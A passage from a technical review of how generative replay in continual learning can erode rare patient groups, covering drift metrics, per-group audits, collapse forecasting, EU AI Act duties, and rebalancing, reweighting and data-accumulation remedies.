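$$d(x,x')^2+W(y,y')^2$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two images, and *W* is the distance between all images labelled *y* in the first dataset and all those labelled *y*′ in the second. The dataset distance can detect that the images labelled "disease" have changed as a set. But it compares labels only through their images, so if the generator swapped "disease" and "no disease" throughout, the distance would still be zero. A 2% group contributes only about 2% of the pairs, and the calculation needs real examples or a detailed summary of them. In Zverev and colleagues' experiments, the measure that stayed stable while StyleGANv2's images got worse was one that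 compares images and labels together.

Precision and recall, which Alemohammad and colleagues used to track quality and variety, also require real images. A generated image usually counts as close to a real one if it lies within the distance that separates neighbouring images in the same set. If a group that makes up 2% of the images disappears, overall recall can drop by at most two percentage points, which is easy to overlook, but recall calculated only on that group's audit images could fall from 80% to almost nothing.

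Recall by group also doesn't require a classifier to sort the generated images, because it uses the group labels of the real ones. It can still fail if the features hardly distinguish the groups, because generated images of the majority will then lie close to the under-represented group's real images. The developer can measure this at hospital A by calculating the group's recall with real majority images in place of generated ones. If the result is 60%, a later recall of 60% could mean that the group has vanished from the generated images.

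Recall usually uses neighbourhoods around the generated images. A malformed scan that is far from the other generated images then gets a very large neighbourhood, which may include many real images that the generator can't reproduce. Drawing the neighbourhoods around the real images avoids this.

### Testing the solver on each group

All these measures assess the generator, but patients depend on the solver, so the most direct check is to run the solver on an audit set and calculate its error rates for each group.

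The size of the audit set limits how small a fall in accuracy this can detect. Suppose the solver used to recognise 80% of the group's sick patients. By the same formula, detecting a fall to 60% takes about 36 sick patients, and detecting a fall to 75% takes about 530. If half of the group's 200 patients at hospital A are sick, detecting the larger fall uses more than a third of them, and there are too few to detect the smaller one. Running the old and new solvers on the same patients makes the comparison more sensitive, but it can't make up for a shortage this large.

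Solver tests can also detect the drift late, because a solver may still recognise a group after the generator has stopped producing it, especially if the solver keeps its old parameters instead of training from scratch. The loss then shows up in a later round, when the generator can no longer be repaired from its own output. Generator checks can catch the problem earlier, and solver tests show whether it has begun to affect patients.

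If the audit set has diagnoses but no group labels, a developer can predict the groups, but the predictor's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is safe to use in this way. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) tested this in a simulation where the group predictor was wrong in about 4% of cases. When the errors fell evenly on both groups, an ordinary fairness correction based on the predicted groups worked almost as well as one that allowed for the errors. When all the errors fell on one group, with the same total error rate, the ordinary correction made the paper's measure of the false-alarm gap worse than it was with no correction.

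### Forecasting the loss before it happens

A developer who still has the original data could try to predict the drift rather than wait to detect it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) forecasts the chance of losing a rare group over six rounds, mainly from generators trained for a single round.

Their forecast starts from the kind of random count that governs drift under finite sampling. Each training set contains *m* fresh real examples and *s* synthetic ones, and the researchers add random noise to *u* of the synthetic ones. If the group's share is *p* in the real data, *q*ₜ in the generator's output and *q̃*ₜ after the noise, the number of its examples in the next training set is

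$$K_{t+1}=\text{Bin}(m,p)+\text{Bin}(s-u,q_t)+\text{Bin}(u,\tilde q_t)$$

where each term is an independent binomial count. With no real data, no noise and a generator that copies its training shares exactly, this is the Wright-Fisher model. A real generator doesn't copy exactly, so its response has to come from experiments. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run a few short chains of generators and save their output.
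2. Use the saved output and real data to build many training sets with a known number of rare examples, and train one new generator on each.
3. Measure how often each of these generators produces rare cases.
4. Use the count formula to turn these measurements into the probability of moving from any number of rare examples in one round to any number in the next.
5. Apply these probabilities six times, and add up the chance of ending with a generator that produces less than half the group's original share.

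Zhang and colleagues tested their forecast of the probability of loss in simulations where they specified the generator's behaviour exactly. Over 2,178 settings, the forecast was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points. Replacing the exact counts with a normal approximation raised the error to 1.85 points. The approximation was worst when the generator tended to omit the group, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

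They then trained ten kinds of generator on points in a plane that formed one large cluster and one small one, with 128 points per round. The forecasts were for the core of the small cluster, where its most typical points lie. The table compares the average errors of these forecasts for five of the generators with the errors of forecasts that ignored how the noise affects a generator's output.

| Generator | Forecast error | Error when ignoring the noise | Outliers on the rare side after six rounds |
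|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 2.6 points | 13.0 points | 13.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 3.3 points | 9.5 points | 15.5% |
| GAN | 5.7 points | 17.3 points | 18.3% |
| DDIM, shortened sampling | 4.9 points | 23.5 points | 12.5% |
| DDIM, standard sampling | 16.4 points | 34.7 points | 47.4% |

The errors for the other five were between 3.3 and 4.9 points. The exception, standard DDIM, is a diffusion method that removes noise without adding randomness at each step. Its samples moved further from the real data in every round, so a generator's behaviour in one round did not predict its later behaviour well. Stopping the sampling procedure early removed most of the outliers and most of the forecast error.

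The researchers tried to spot such cases in advance by measuring how much of the output on the rare side still lay in the core. Between the third and fifth rounds, this fraction fell by about 18% for standard DDIM and by no more than 7% for the others. The check works for large failures but can miss small ones. When they tested it on five generators they hadn't used to design it, it classified four as stable, but only two of those met every accuracy criterion, and the other two narrowly missed.

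A test on Fashion-MNIST showed the risk of relying on counts most clearly. T-shirts were the common class and bags the rare one, at 20% of the real data. The core consisted of the more typical bags, meaning those a fixed classifier recognised at least as confidently as the median real bag. In each round, 72 of the 128 training images were real, and the previous generator produced the other 56 from internal codes with added noise.

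After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. In each round, the noise made typical bags less typical but also turned some T-shirts into images that passed for bags, so the bag count hid the loss. A Fréchet distance based on the classifier's features detected the change, rising from 12.3 to 20.5.

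The noise caused much of this loss, since without it the typical bags kept 82% of their share. Replay doesn't normally add such noise, but a generator that blurs its images could have a similar effect. The correction for classifier error wouldn't help if the developer used error rates measured on real images, because the distorted T-shirts raise the false positive rate.

The developer can check for this with little effort by recording, at hospital A, the median score that the group classifier gives to the group's real images. In later rounds, about half of the images assigned to the group should score above that median. In the bag experiment, the figure would have been under 30%. A fraction well above one half would also be a bad sign, because the generator would be producing mostly typical cases and losing the unusual ones.

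The forecasts' usefulness for continual learning depends on whether a group keeps appearing in new real data. Every round of the image experiments included at least eight fresh real images drawn from the original mixture, which resembles the situation of a group treated at every hospital. A group seen only at hospital A has *p* = 0 in the later real data. The count formula allows this case, but the experiments didn't test it. New tasks would also change what the generator has to learn, so its behaviour at hospital A might not predict its behaviour at hospital C.

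The method also takes many training runs. On Fashion-MNIST it needed 5,694 to bring the average error down to about 4 points. Running full chains and interpolating between them was worse, with an error of 6.4 points after 18,816 runs. Either number of runs is practical for a small network trained on 128 images but not for a large image generator. The initial chains also ran for up to five rounds, so the forecasts aren't based entirely on single rounds.

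### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act will require some developers to deal with this kind of drift. It covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that biased outputs will shape a system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. They must also take suitable steps to counter any loops that remain.

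Generative replay appears to fit this description, since the generator's output becomes the training data for the next generator and solver. This duty would apply to an X-ray classifier that keeps training at each hospital after its sale, but not to one that finished all its rounds of replay before the sale, even if it had drifted just as far.

An explanatory passage of the EU AI Act describes biases in such systems as "inclined to gradually increase". The experiments on groups only partly support this, because bias grew in some of them but not others. Another passage presents monitoring after sale as a way to address the risks of systems that keep learning faster. Article 15 doesn't specify how to measure a feedback loop or how much bias is acceptable. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness.

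The European Union postponed these duties in the 2026 amendment. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the ones on medical devices, so the later date would normally apply to a diagnostic classifier. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

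## Rebalancing and reweighting the replayed data

A developer who finds that a group's share of the replayed data has shrunk can often correct this without changing the generator. The developer can select replay samples to fill a quota for each group, or keep every sample and give those from under-represented groups more weight in the solver's loss. Either way, the developer has to decide what share the group should have.

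### Three possible targets

The 2% group supplied 200 of hospital A's 10,000 images. Suppose that it makes up 6% of the people hospital A serves, and that the generator now produces it only 1% of the time. The developer could restore the original share, match the population, or give the group and the majority half of the images each. This is what each choice involves for 10,000 replayed images:

| Target | Group's share | Images to generate for a quota | Weight of each group image | Effective sample size |
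|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original share | 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 9,900 |
| Population served | 6% | 60,000 | 6 | 8,000 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 500,000 | 50 | 400 |

To fill a quota, the developer generates extra images and discards most of those that show the majority. To use weights instead, the developer keeps the first 10,000 images, of which about 100 show the under-represented group. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images that would estimate an overall average about as precisely. It falls to about 400 if the two groups are given equal total weight, because 100 images then carry as much weight as the other 9,900.

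Replay matches joint training only when the group keeps its original share. Using the population share also corrects an imbalance that existed before replay began, and equal shares give the group's average error the same weight as the majority's. Wyllie and colleagues used equal shares in their experiments but doubt that any distribution is a neutral standard for the best mix.

*Deep Generative Dual Memory Network for Continual Learning* (2017) gives an early rule for keeping the original shares. Once the data exceed the memory limit, new examples make up the same fraction of the training set as they do of all examples seen so far, but never less than a minimum κ. If tasks are of equal size, the *i*-th task gets its balanced share of 1/*i* until 1/*i* falls below κ. If κ is 10%, new data make up a fixed 10% from the eleventh task on, and the old tasks' shares start to decay again.

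The target also has to cover diagnoses. In the earlier fairness example, 30% of majority patients and 50% of patients in the small group had the disease. Equal quotas for all four combinations of group and diagnosis would raise the majority's rate in the replayed data to 50%. A solver that learned this rate would predict a 50% risk for a majority patient whose true risk is 30%. The developer can avoid this error by setting quotas that preserve each group's disease rate.

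### Filling quotas with STAR

STAR, the rebalancing method that Wyllie and colleagues tested in their chains of generators and classifiers, fills quotas separately for each training batch. It needs a batch size *b* and a budget of *r* extra images (not the mixing ratio *r* used earlier).

1. Draw a pool of *b* + *r* images from the previous generator or, where available, from real data.
2. Predict each image's class and group with classifiers.
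3. Multiply the target shares by *b* to get a quota for each combination of class and group. With two classes, two groups and equal shares, each quota is *b*/4.
4. Fill each quota from the pool as far as possible.
5. If some quotas remain unfilled, complete the batch at random, and train on it.

The paper describes the last step in two ways. In the main text, the missing images come from the rest of the pool, while in the printed algorithm, the generator produces new ones. Either way, most of the added images will show the majority group.

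Wyllie and colleagues usually set the budget to a quarter of the batch size, which limits how much STAR can do for a very rare group. With a batch of 256 and a budget of 64, the pool has 320 images. About six of them come from a group that makes up 2% of the data, while the group's combined quota is 128. If the rest of the pool completes the batch, the group's share rises from 2% to only 2.5%, and if new draws complete it, to about 3.5%. Filling the quota would take about 6,400 draws per batch. They limited the budget to represent the resources that intervening requires, but a developer with a fast generator could use a much larger one.

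The gain could compound if STAR also selected the training data for each new generator. A 2% share that grew by a quarter each round would reach about 19% after ten rounds, if each generator reproduced the shares in its training data.

### Where STAR helped

STAR made classifiers fairer on three of the four image sets when only the labels passed down the chain. When the generators were chained too, Wyllie and colleagues found that using STAR to rebalance the generators' training data preserved classes and groups better than rebalancing only the classifiers' data. It also produced fairer, though somewhat less accurate, classifiers on ColoredMNIST and CelebA. But the share of men in the generated CelebA faces still fell, and on ColoredSVHN the classifiers were less fair than when only their own data was rebalanced, even though the generators' output was more balanced.

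When real data was added in a test on ColoredMNIST, the ranking changed and rebalancing the classifiers' batches worked better. Half of the generators' training data was real, but its makeup followed the classifier's predictions, as if people whom the model served badly had stopped contributing data. The rebalancing kept the classifiers from skewing this real data, which in turn protected the generators.

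On FairFace, STAR's quotas only partly balanced the training batches. Without STAR, the batches consisted mainly of older white men. STAR increased the number of younger white women, but the first generator had produced too few faces of the six other races to fill their quotas, and large differences in accuracy remained. The original photographs were roughly balanced by race, so the generator and the unreliable race classifier created the shortage. A larger budget might have yielded more of the missing faces if the generator produced them at all.

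### When fairness measures disagree

On ColoredMNIST with a fixed generator, STAR kept reducing the demographic parity difference over 40 rounds, but after round 15 the equalised odds difference and the accuracy gap between the groups began to grow.

The conflict arises because 70% of the green digits in the original images, but only 30% of the red ones, belonged to the favoured class. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity difference of 40 points. A classifier can reduce this to zero only by making mistakes, with the two groups' error rates adding up to at least 40 points. STAR's equal quotas remove the link between colour and class from the training batches, which pushes the classifier towards a smaller difference and more errors.

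Whether this is an improvement depends on what the labels mean. STAR is meant to simulate algorithmic reparation, the use of models to redress past discrimination. A classifier whose predictions differ from the original labels may be fairer if those labels record biased loan decisions, but if they record who was ill, it misses sick patients or classifies healthy ones as ill. *FairReweighing* (2025), a paper on weighting data for fair predictions, gives the same reason for rejecting demographic parity. Its method aims for predictions that don't depend on group among people with the same true outcome.

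### Weighting samples by how real they look

Quotas require group labels, but a developer can also estimate directly how much the generator under-produces each kind of image. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an image under the target distribution and *q*(*x*) its probability under the generator. The importance weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose each generated image is weighted by its probability under the real data divided by its probability under the generator. The solver's expected loss over the weighted generated images is then the same as over real ones. For most generators, neither probability is known. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, estimated the ratio with a classifier that separates real images from generated ones.

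Suppose that the classifier trains on *n*ᵣ real and *n*₉ generated images. If it learns perfectly, the probability it assigns to "real" is

$$c(x)=\frac{n_r\,p(x)}{n_r\,p(x)+n_g\,q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_g}{n_r}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where *n*₉ in the text is the count written *n*_g in the formula. For example, let the group make up 2% of the real images but 0.5% of the generated ones, and let the classifier train on equal numbers of each. Among images of the group, real ones outnumber generated ones by four to one. The classifier gives these images a probability of 0.8, and their weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The majority's images get a weight of about 0.985. The group's weighted share is 0.5% × 4, or 2%, as intended, and nobody had to label the group.

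### Rare and missing groups

The weights are right on average but unreliable when the generator rarely produces the group. If the group makes up only 0.05% of the output, its weight must be 40. A replay set of 1,000 images then has a 61% chance of containing no images of the group. In the other 39% of cases, the group's weighted share averages about 5%. Small classifier errors also matter more, because a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, while 0.99 gives a weight of 99.

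If the generator never produces the group, there are no images of it to weight. The remaining images all get a weight of 0.98, and rescaling the weights to average 1 removes even that small sign of a problem. Grover and colleagues state that the generator must be able to produce everything in the target distribution that matters for the calculation. Drawing more samples therefore solves the problem only when the generator produces the group at least occasionally.

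They also describe three ways to stabilise the weights. Self-normalisation divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, and it worked best in their experiments. Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example with a weight of 4, a power of one half reduces the weight to 2, which restores the group's share to only 1% instead of 2%. Clipping sets a minimum weight, because the classifier may give a usable image almost no weight due to a tiny flaw. One reasonable-looking generated character had a low weight, possibly because of a small blurred speck.

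Such flaws could make the weights useless for replay. A classifier as accurate as the one Zverev and colleagues trained to detect replayed images would give almost all of those images weights close to zero, and the differences between the weights would reflect traces left by the generator more than group membership.

Grover and colleagues' classification results suggest the same caution. They trained a solver on Omniglot, a set of more than 1,600 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each:

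| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images | 66.0% |
| Real and generated, equal weights | 66.0% |
| Real and generated, importance weights | 68.2% |
| Generated only, equal weights | 44.3% |
| Generated only, importance weights | 44.8% |

The weights clearly helped when the solver also had real images. With only generated images, which are all that generative replay has for an old task, the gain was half a point, less than the measurement uncertainty. Omniglot's classes are equally common, so the experiment does not measure how well the weights restore a rare class.

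### Finding a reference for the weights

The real-versus-generated classifier needs real data, which the learner no longer has once it leaves hospital A. The developer can train the classifier before leaving, but the weights it gives samples apply only to hospital A's generator. Training at hospital B produces a new generator with different errors. Hospital A would then have to train a new classifier on site, or the developer would have to correct the samples before adding them to the next generator's training set. Grover and colleagues correct samples by generating a batch of images, keeping one chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and repeating the process.

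For a GAN, the discriminator can supply the weights. *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2021) uses this method for generators trained with privacy noise. The discriminator is already trained under the privacy guarantee, so computing the weights uses no more of the privacy budget. Hospital A could send the discriminator along with the generator, although the discriminator would still be out of date after the next round.

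In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) applied importance weights one step earlier, to the generator's training data. They combined a large biased dataset with a smaller reference dataset that had the desired share of each group, and neither dataset needed group labels. They trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and used its output to weight the biased data.

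In one test, women's faces made up 90% of the biased dataset and half of the reference dataset. The weights reduced the error in the generated gender shares by an average of 49% compared with equal weighting. A classifier classified 52 of 100 generated faces as women and 48 as men. Training on the reference data alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased data were still useful.

Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also warn that the additional minority faces vary less in other ways, because the generator learned them from few examples. For replay, hospital A's audit images could serve as the reference set, but they would then no longer be an independent test. The reference set must also represent every hospital. Like the local filters that Qiao and colleagues studied, weights based on hospital C's patients would suppress images of patients treated only at hospital A.

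### Replaying difficult classes more often

Younis and Seeger (2024), in *Data-Free Generative Replay for Class-Incremental Learning on Imbalanced Data*, designed a replay method for classes of unequal size in which the generator learns from the classifier and never trains on real images. The classifier stores the average and variance of its internal features, and the developer also saves these statistics for each class at the last feature layer. The generator learns to make images that the classifier assigns to the requested class and whose features match the stored statistics. Further loss terms encourage varied and smooth images.

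The classifier then trains on new real images and replayed old ones, with the loss

$$L=(1-m)\,L_{\text{real}}+m\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where *m* is the number of old classes divided by the number of all classes so far. With six old classes and four new ones, replay gets 60% of the weight, an average of one tenth per class. For the real images, the method uses focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. An image recognised with 90% confidence keeps only 1% of its usual loss, while one at 50% keeps a quarter. Difficult images therefore count for more.

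A step called replay adjustment rebalances the replayed data. During training, the developer tracks the average loss for each replayed class and requests more images of the classes with the highest losses. Younis and Seeger tested this on three tasks with ten classes in total. In the unbalanced versions of the tasks, each class kept between 10% and 100% of its images.

| Method | MNIST, balanced | MNIST, unbalanced | Fashion-MNIST, balanced | Fashion-MNIST, unbalanced |
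|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no replay | 41.5% | 41.1% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Smith and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% | 32.9% |
| New method without adjustment | 81.7% | 81.5% | 45.1% | 40.3% |
| New method with adjustment | 88.4% | 88.5% | 46.6% | 43.6% |

Adjustment raised accuracy by about 7 points on MNIST whether or not the classes were balanced, so it seems to help with classes that are hard to remember, not specifically with rare ones. The Fashion-MNIST results are weak in absolute terms. The last task contains four of the ten classes, so a classifier that forgot everything else could still score 40%.

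The averages also hide large differences between classes. On balanced MNIST, final accuracy was 60% for the digit 5 and 61% for the digit 9, but above 99% for all four digits in the last task. Younis and Seeger give no such breakdown for the unbalanced data. The rarest class there, the digit 8, arrived in the last task and was never replayed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how replay affects very rare classes. Younis and Seeger also did not measure results for groups within classes.

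### Weighting the new data instead

*Time to Fake It* compared several possible causes of unfairness between groups in continually trained deepfake detectors and concluded that under-representation alone doesn't explain it. Groups with a small share of the training data also had a small share of the stored replay samples. But the mechanisms that other continual learning methods use to protect old knowledge did not consistently disadvantage these groups. Restoring a group's share may therefore not restore its accuracy.

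Park, Kim and Whang (2024) address another cause in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*. Learning from new examples can directly undo what the model has learned about an old group. Their method, fairness-aware sample weighting (FSW), uses stored real examples instead of generated ones and reweights only the new data.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that loss fastest, so training moves the other way. For a small training step on a new example *d*, the loss of an old group *G* changes roughly as follows:

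$$L_{\text{new}}(G)\approx L_{\text{old}}(G)-\eta\,\nabla L(G)\cdot\nabla L(d)$$

Here η is the step size. If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90°, their dot product is negative and the group's loss rises. In a small example with three classes, the new class's gradient was at 127° to the gradient of one old class, which the model forgot, and at 88° to the gradient of the other, which it kept.

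Before each pass through the new data, FSW gives every new example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the differences in loss between groups plus a multiple of the average loss on the new task. Because the formula above is linear in the weights, a standard linear-programming solver can find them. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1, so the method in effect leaves out the most harmful new examples.

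On MNIST, FSW raised average accuracy from 91.2% to 92.5% and reduced the average deviation of the classes' error rates from 5.1 to 3.2 points. Joint training reached 98.9% accuracy and a deviation of 0.3 points. On a version of MNIST where the background colour defined the groups, FSW reduced the disparity between groups only from 12.6 to 11.9 points, which is within the reported variation.

FSW stored 32 real examples per group. A learner with generative replay could calculate each group's gradient from generated images instead, but Park and colleagues did not test this. If those images were wrong, FSW would protect the wrong features. Hospital A could calculate the gradient from its own images and send only the result. However, it would have to do this on every pass through the new data, and gradients can reveal information about patients.

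### Selecting samples for a language model

A language model can generate far more text than it needs for replay, so developers have to choose which samples to keep. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, did this in three steps:

1. Show the original base model two examples of an old task and have it write similar questions and answers. The base model is better at this than its later versions, which tend to lose the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
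2. Have the latest model rewrite the answers.
3. Sort the results into 20 clusters by similarity, and keep those nearest to the cluster centres.

They trained Llama-2-7b, an openly available model, on sequences of five and ten language tasks. The score measures how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers. The five-task results are averages over three task orders.

| Training method | Five tasks | Ten tasks |
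|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no replay | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Random 1% of old data | 49.7 | 60.6 |
| Random 10% of old data | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Self-synthesised rehearsal | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Joint training | 53.1 | 64.7 |

Self-written examples thus did better than stored real ones and came close to joint training. The prompts still relied on real data, using 1% of the original examples, although Huang and colleagues suggest that people could write these instead. Each old task's synthetic set was generated once and then kept, so errors did not pass from one generator to the next. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a later method that also uses the model itself to reconstruct its general training data, then mixes in data for a new domain.

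Clustering can help or harm a rare group. If the group's texts are distinctive enough to form a cluster, and each cluster supplies the same number of samples, the group's share rises to 5%. If its texts are scattered among the majority's clusters, they lie far from the centres and selection removes them. Huang and colleagues report only averages over tasks, which would hide either outcome. Clustering doesn't seem to explain the good results. It improved the five-task score by only 0.4 points when applied to the stored real data with 1% kept, and made no difference with 10% kept.

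### Reusing a few rare samples

Rebalancing may spread the errors of a few rare samples, an objection Wyllie and colleagues raise against their own method, STAR. STAR selects a rare group's images more often than others, which exposes them to more rounds of mislabelling and may speed up collapse in that part of the data.

The risk depends partly on whether the developer repeats old samples or generates new ones. Suppose a batch needs 128 images of the group and the developer repeats six images about 21 times each. If the old solver has an independent 20% chance of mislabeling each image, there is a 10% chance that at least half of the six labels are wrong. If the developer instead generates 128 different images, that chance is practically zero. With 500 samples per old task, Shen and colleagues found that newly generated faces were more varied than a fixed set of stored ones by all three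 of their measures, though they did not measure rare groups separately.

New samples don't help if the labeling errors are systematic, as with a faint form of the disease. Raising the group's weight from 1 to 6 then multiplies the influence of the wrong labels by six as well. An unreliable group classifier causes a similar problem. With the error rates used in the last section, most of the patients in a 2% group's quota would belong to the majority.

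This is a good reason to prefer modest targets and to check a group's labels before increasing its weight. Rebalancing is still worthwhile, because a group that keeps shrinking will eventually have no correct examples left.

### Rebalancing without group labels

Quotas and FSW both require data on who belongs to which group. A developer may not have that data, or may have no legal right to use it despite the EU's exception for correcting bias.

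Several methods weight samples by other properties. *LiLAW* (2025) learns weights from each sample's difficulty, without using class frequencies or protected attributes. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reduces the influence of words that a language model already predicts with high confidence, so that training concentrates on the less certain and often rarer ones. It motivates this with a normal distribution whose variance is multiplied by a factor λ < 1 in each round. If concentrating on improbable samples multiplies the variance by η, the variance stays stable when λη is about 1. For example, λ = 0.8 requires an η of about 1.25.

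Such weights can't separate rare patients from malformed images, since both are improbable and difficult. They may also have no effect. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) weighted replay samples by how crowded their neighbourhood was in the model's feature space. On MNIST digits learned in stages, moderately favouring either isolated or crowded samples made no measurable difference to accuracy or forgetting, and extreme weights made results worse.

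Another approach is to minimise the loss on whichever part of the data currently has the highest loss. Wyllie and colleagues point out that this may protect a different badly served group instead of the one the developer is concerned about.

The hospital is often a more useful label because the developer knows which hospital each generator or batch represents and can set a quota for each hospital without sensitive data about patients. Preserving hospital A's share of the replay also preserves the share of a group treated only there, as long as the generator still reproduces hospital A's patients in the right proportions.

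## Keeping the generator close to the real data

Quotas and weights correct a generator's samples after it has made them, so they can't restore kinds of patients that no longer appear in those samples. A developer can also act earlier, by giving each new generator some real data or by changing how it learns from the previous one.

### What a little real data does

Suppose that a fraction α of each round's training data is real and contains the group at its original share *p*₀. The rest comes from the previous generator, which produces the group at *c* times its share of that generator's training data. If *m*ₜ is the group's share of the training data in round *t*, its expected share in the next round is

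$$m_{t+1}=\alpha\,p_0+(1-\alpha)\,c\,m_t$$

If the generator preserves shares on average (*c* = 1), each round multiplies the expected distance from *p*₀ by 1 − α. For example, if chance has cut the 2% group to 1%, training with 10% real data raises its expected share to 1.65% after ten rounds. Without real data, its expected share would stay at 1%.

If a generator under-produces the group by a fifth, *c* = 0.8. The group's share then settles at α*p*₀/(1 − (1 − α)*c*), which is 0.71% when 10% of the training data is real and 1.67% when half is. Real data therefore stops the decline, but when the real fraction is small, the share settles well below its original value.

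Generative replay seldom has real data for old tasks. Real images from later hospitals move a group's share of the generated data towards its share in those images, which is zero for patients treated only at hospital A.

One way round this would be for every hospital to keep its own generator in training and exchange samples with the others. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks of this kind. Each generator always trains on its own real data, with weight 1, and on synthetic data from the network, with weight λ, so the real fraction is α = 1/(1 + λ). Under the paper's assumptions, the generators return to a nearby equilibrium after a small disturbance if λ is small enough, and λ must be smaller when the generators influence each other strongly. Some limit is necessary because a generator that doubled every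 deviation from the original share, for instance, would need more than half real data to keep 2(1 − α) below 1.

A stable equilibrium can still be bad for a rare group. Wei and colleagues show that exchanging samples makes the generators more alike, so hospital A's generator would come to resemble the others. Their diversity result is about differences between generators, not about groups within one generator's output. Hospital A would also have to retrain in every round, which most continual-learning systems assume it cannot do.

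### Accumulating data instead of replacing them

Most early studies of model collapse assumed that each generation's synthetic data replace the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead let the data accumulate, training each model on the original real data and all the synthetic data produced so far, and the collapse no longer occurred.

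The group example shows why this works against random drift. Start with 1,000 real images, 20 of them from the group, and add 1,000 generated images per round. The first addition makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the tenth only an eleventh, so each new sampling error counts for less. The variances of these errors add up to

$$\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N}\Big(\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\frac1{4^2}+\cdots\Big)\approx 0.64\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N}$$

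When each round's generated data is added to the earlier data, the standard deviation of the group's share stays below 0.36 percentage points no matter how many rounds follow. If the new data replaced the old instead, the standard deviation would reach 1.4 points after ten rounds and keep growing.

Systematic errors behave differently from random ones. The table compares three ways of choosing the training data for a group that starts at 2% of the data. The middle columns give the group's expected share when every generator under-produces it by a fifth, and the last column gives the random variation in that share when the generators are unbiased.

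| Training data in each round | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 100 rounds | Standard deviation after 10 rounds, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 samples only | 0.21% | practically 0 | 1.4 points |
| 100 real images and 900 latest samples | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.9 points |
| All real and synthetic images so far | 1.32% | 0.85% | 0.3 points |

Accumulation does best over ten rounds, but the rare group's share keeps falling because the original images make up less and less of the pool. Alemohammad and colleagues likewise found that keeping the original images only slowed the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated synthetic data only by random sampling and left deterministic generation, such as always choosing the most likely output, to later work. Deterministic generation would cause the largest systematic loss for a rare group.

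### The dispute over what collapse means

*Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that replacing real data causes collapse in three further settings: fitting normal distributions, estimating a density from data points, and fine-tuning language models. In the same settings, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* found that adding synthetic data to the existing data prevents collapse.

Other researchers are less optimistic. According to *ForTIFAI*, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models or datasets don't reliably prevent it. But Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) criticised many earlier studies for simulating collapse under unrealistic conditions, such as training only on synthetic data.

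Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean a test error that grows without limit. They found at least three other phenomena in the literature under the same name: output that narrows to one or a few modes, output that spreads towards uniformity, and artefacts that grow from model to model. Both sides could be right about a model whose error is 10% with real data and settles at 12% with synthetic data mixed in, because the error does not grow without limit but the synthetic data have still done lasting harm.

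A limit on the average error still does little to protect a rare group, and none of these definitions requires checking how a particular group was affected.

### What a continual learner could accumulate

If the learner could keep hospital A's real images, it could train on them directly and would not need replay. For a hospital, the main obstacle to keeping them is privacy. Storage is rarely a problem. Shen and colleagues give 0.3 MB as the size of a stored face image, so 10,000 images of that size from each of ten hospitals would take about 30 GB. Storage might matter more to a network operator with small devices.

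The learner can instead keep the first synthetic images made at each hospital, with their first labels, and reuse them in every later round. These images are only one copy away from the real patients. If the generator under-produces the group by a fifth, the group's share of hospital A's replayed images would stay at 1.6% however many hospitals followed. The first generator's mistakes would also remain, but later generators would not add to them.

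Synthetic images are not automatically private. Shen and colleagues used two face-recognition networks to compare generated faces with the training faces and found similarities close to zero. This is encouraging for typical people, but it is weaker evidence of privacy for small groups. A generator with only a handful of examples of a group may copy them, and a few copies would hardly change the average similarity.

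### Ten real patients or unlimited synthetic ones

Where the rules allow a small store of real images, the developer has to decide whether it would be more useful than a generator. A random store of 500 images from hospital A would contain ten from the 2% group on average, but could easily contain six or fourteen. If only ten of the group's 200 original patients had a particular form of the disease, there is a 60% chance that the store would contain none of them.

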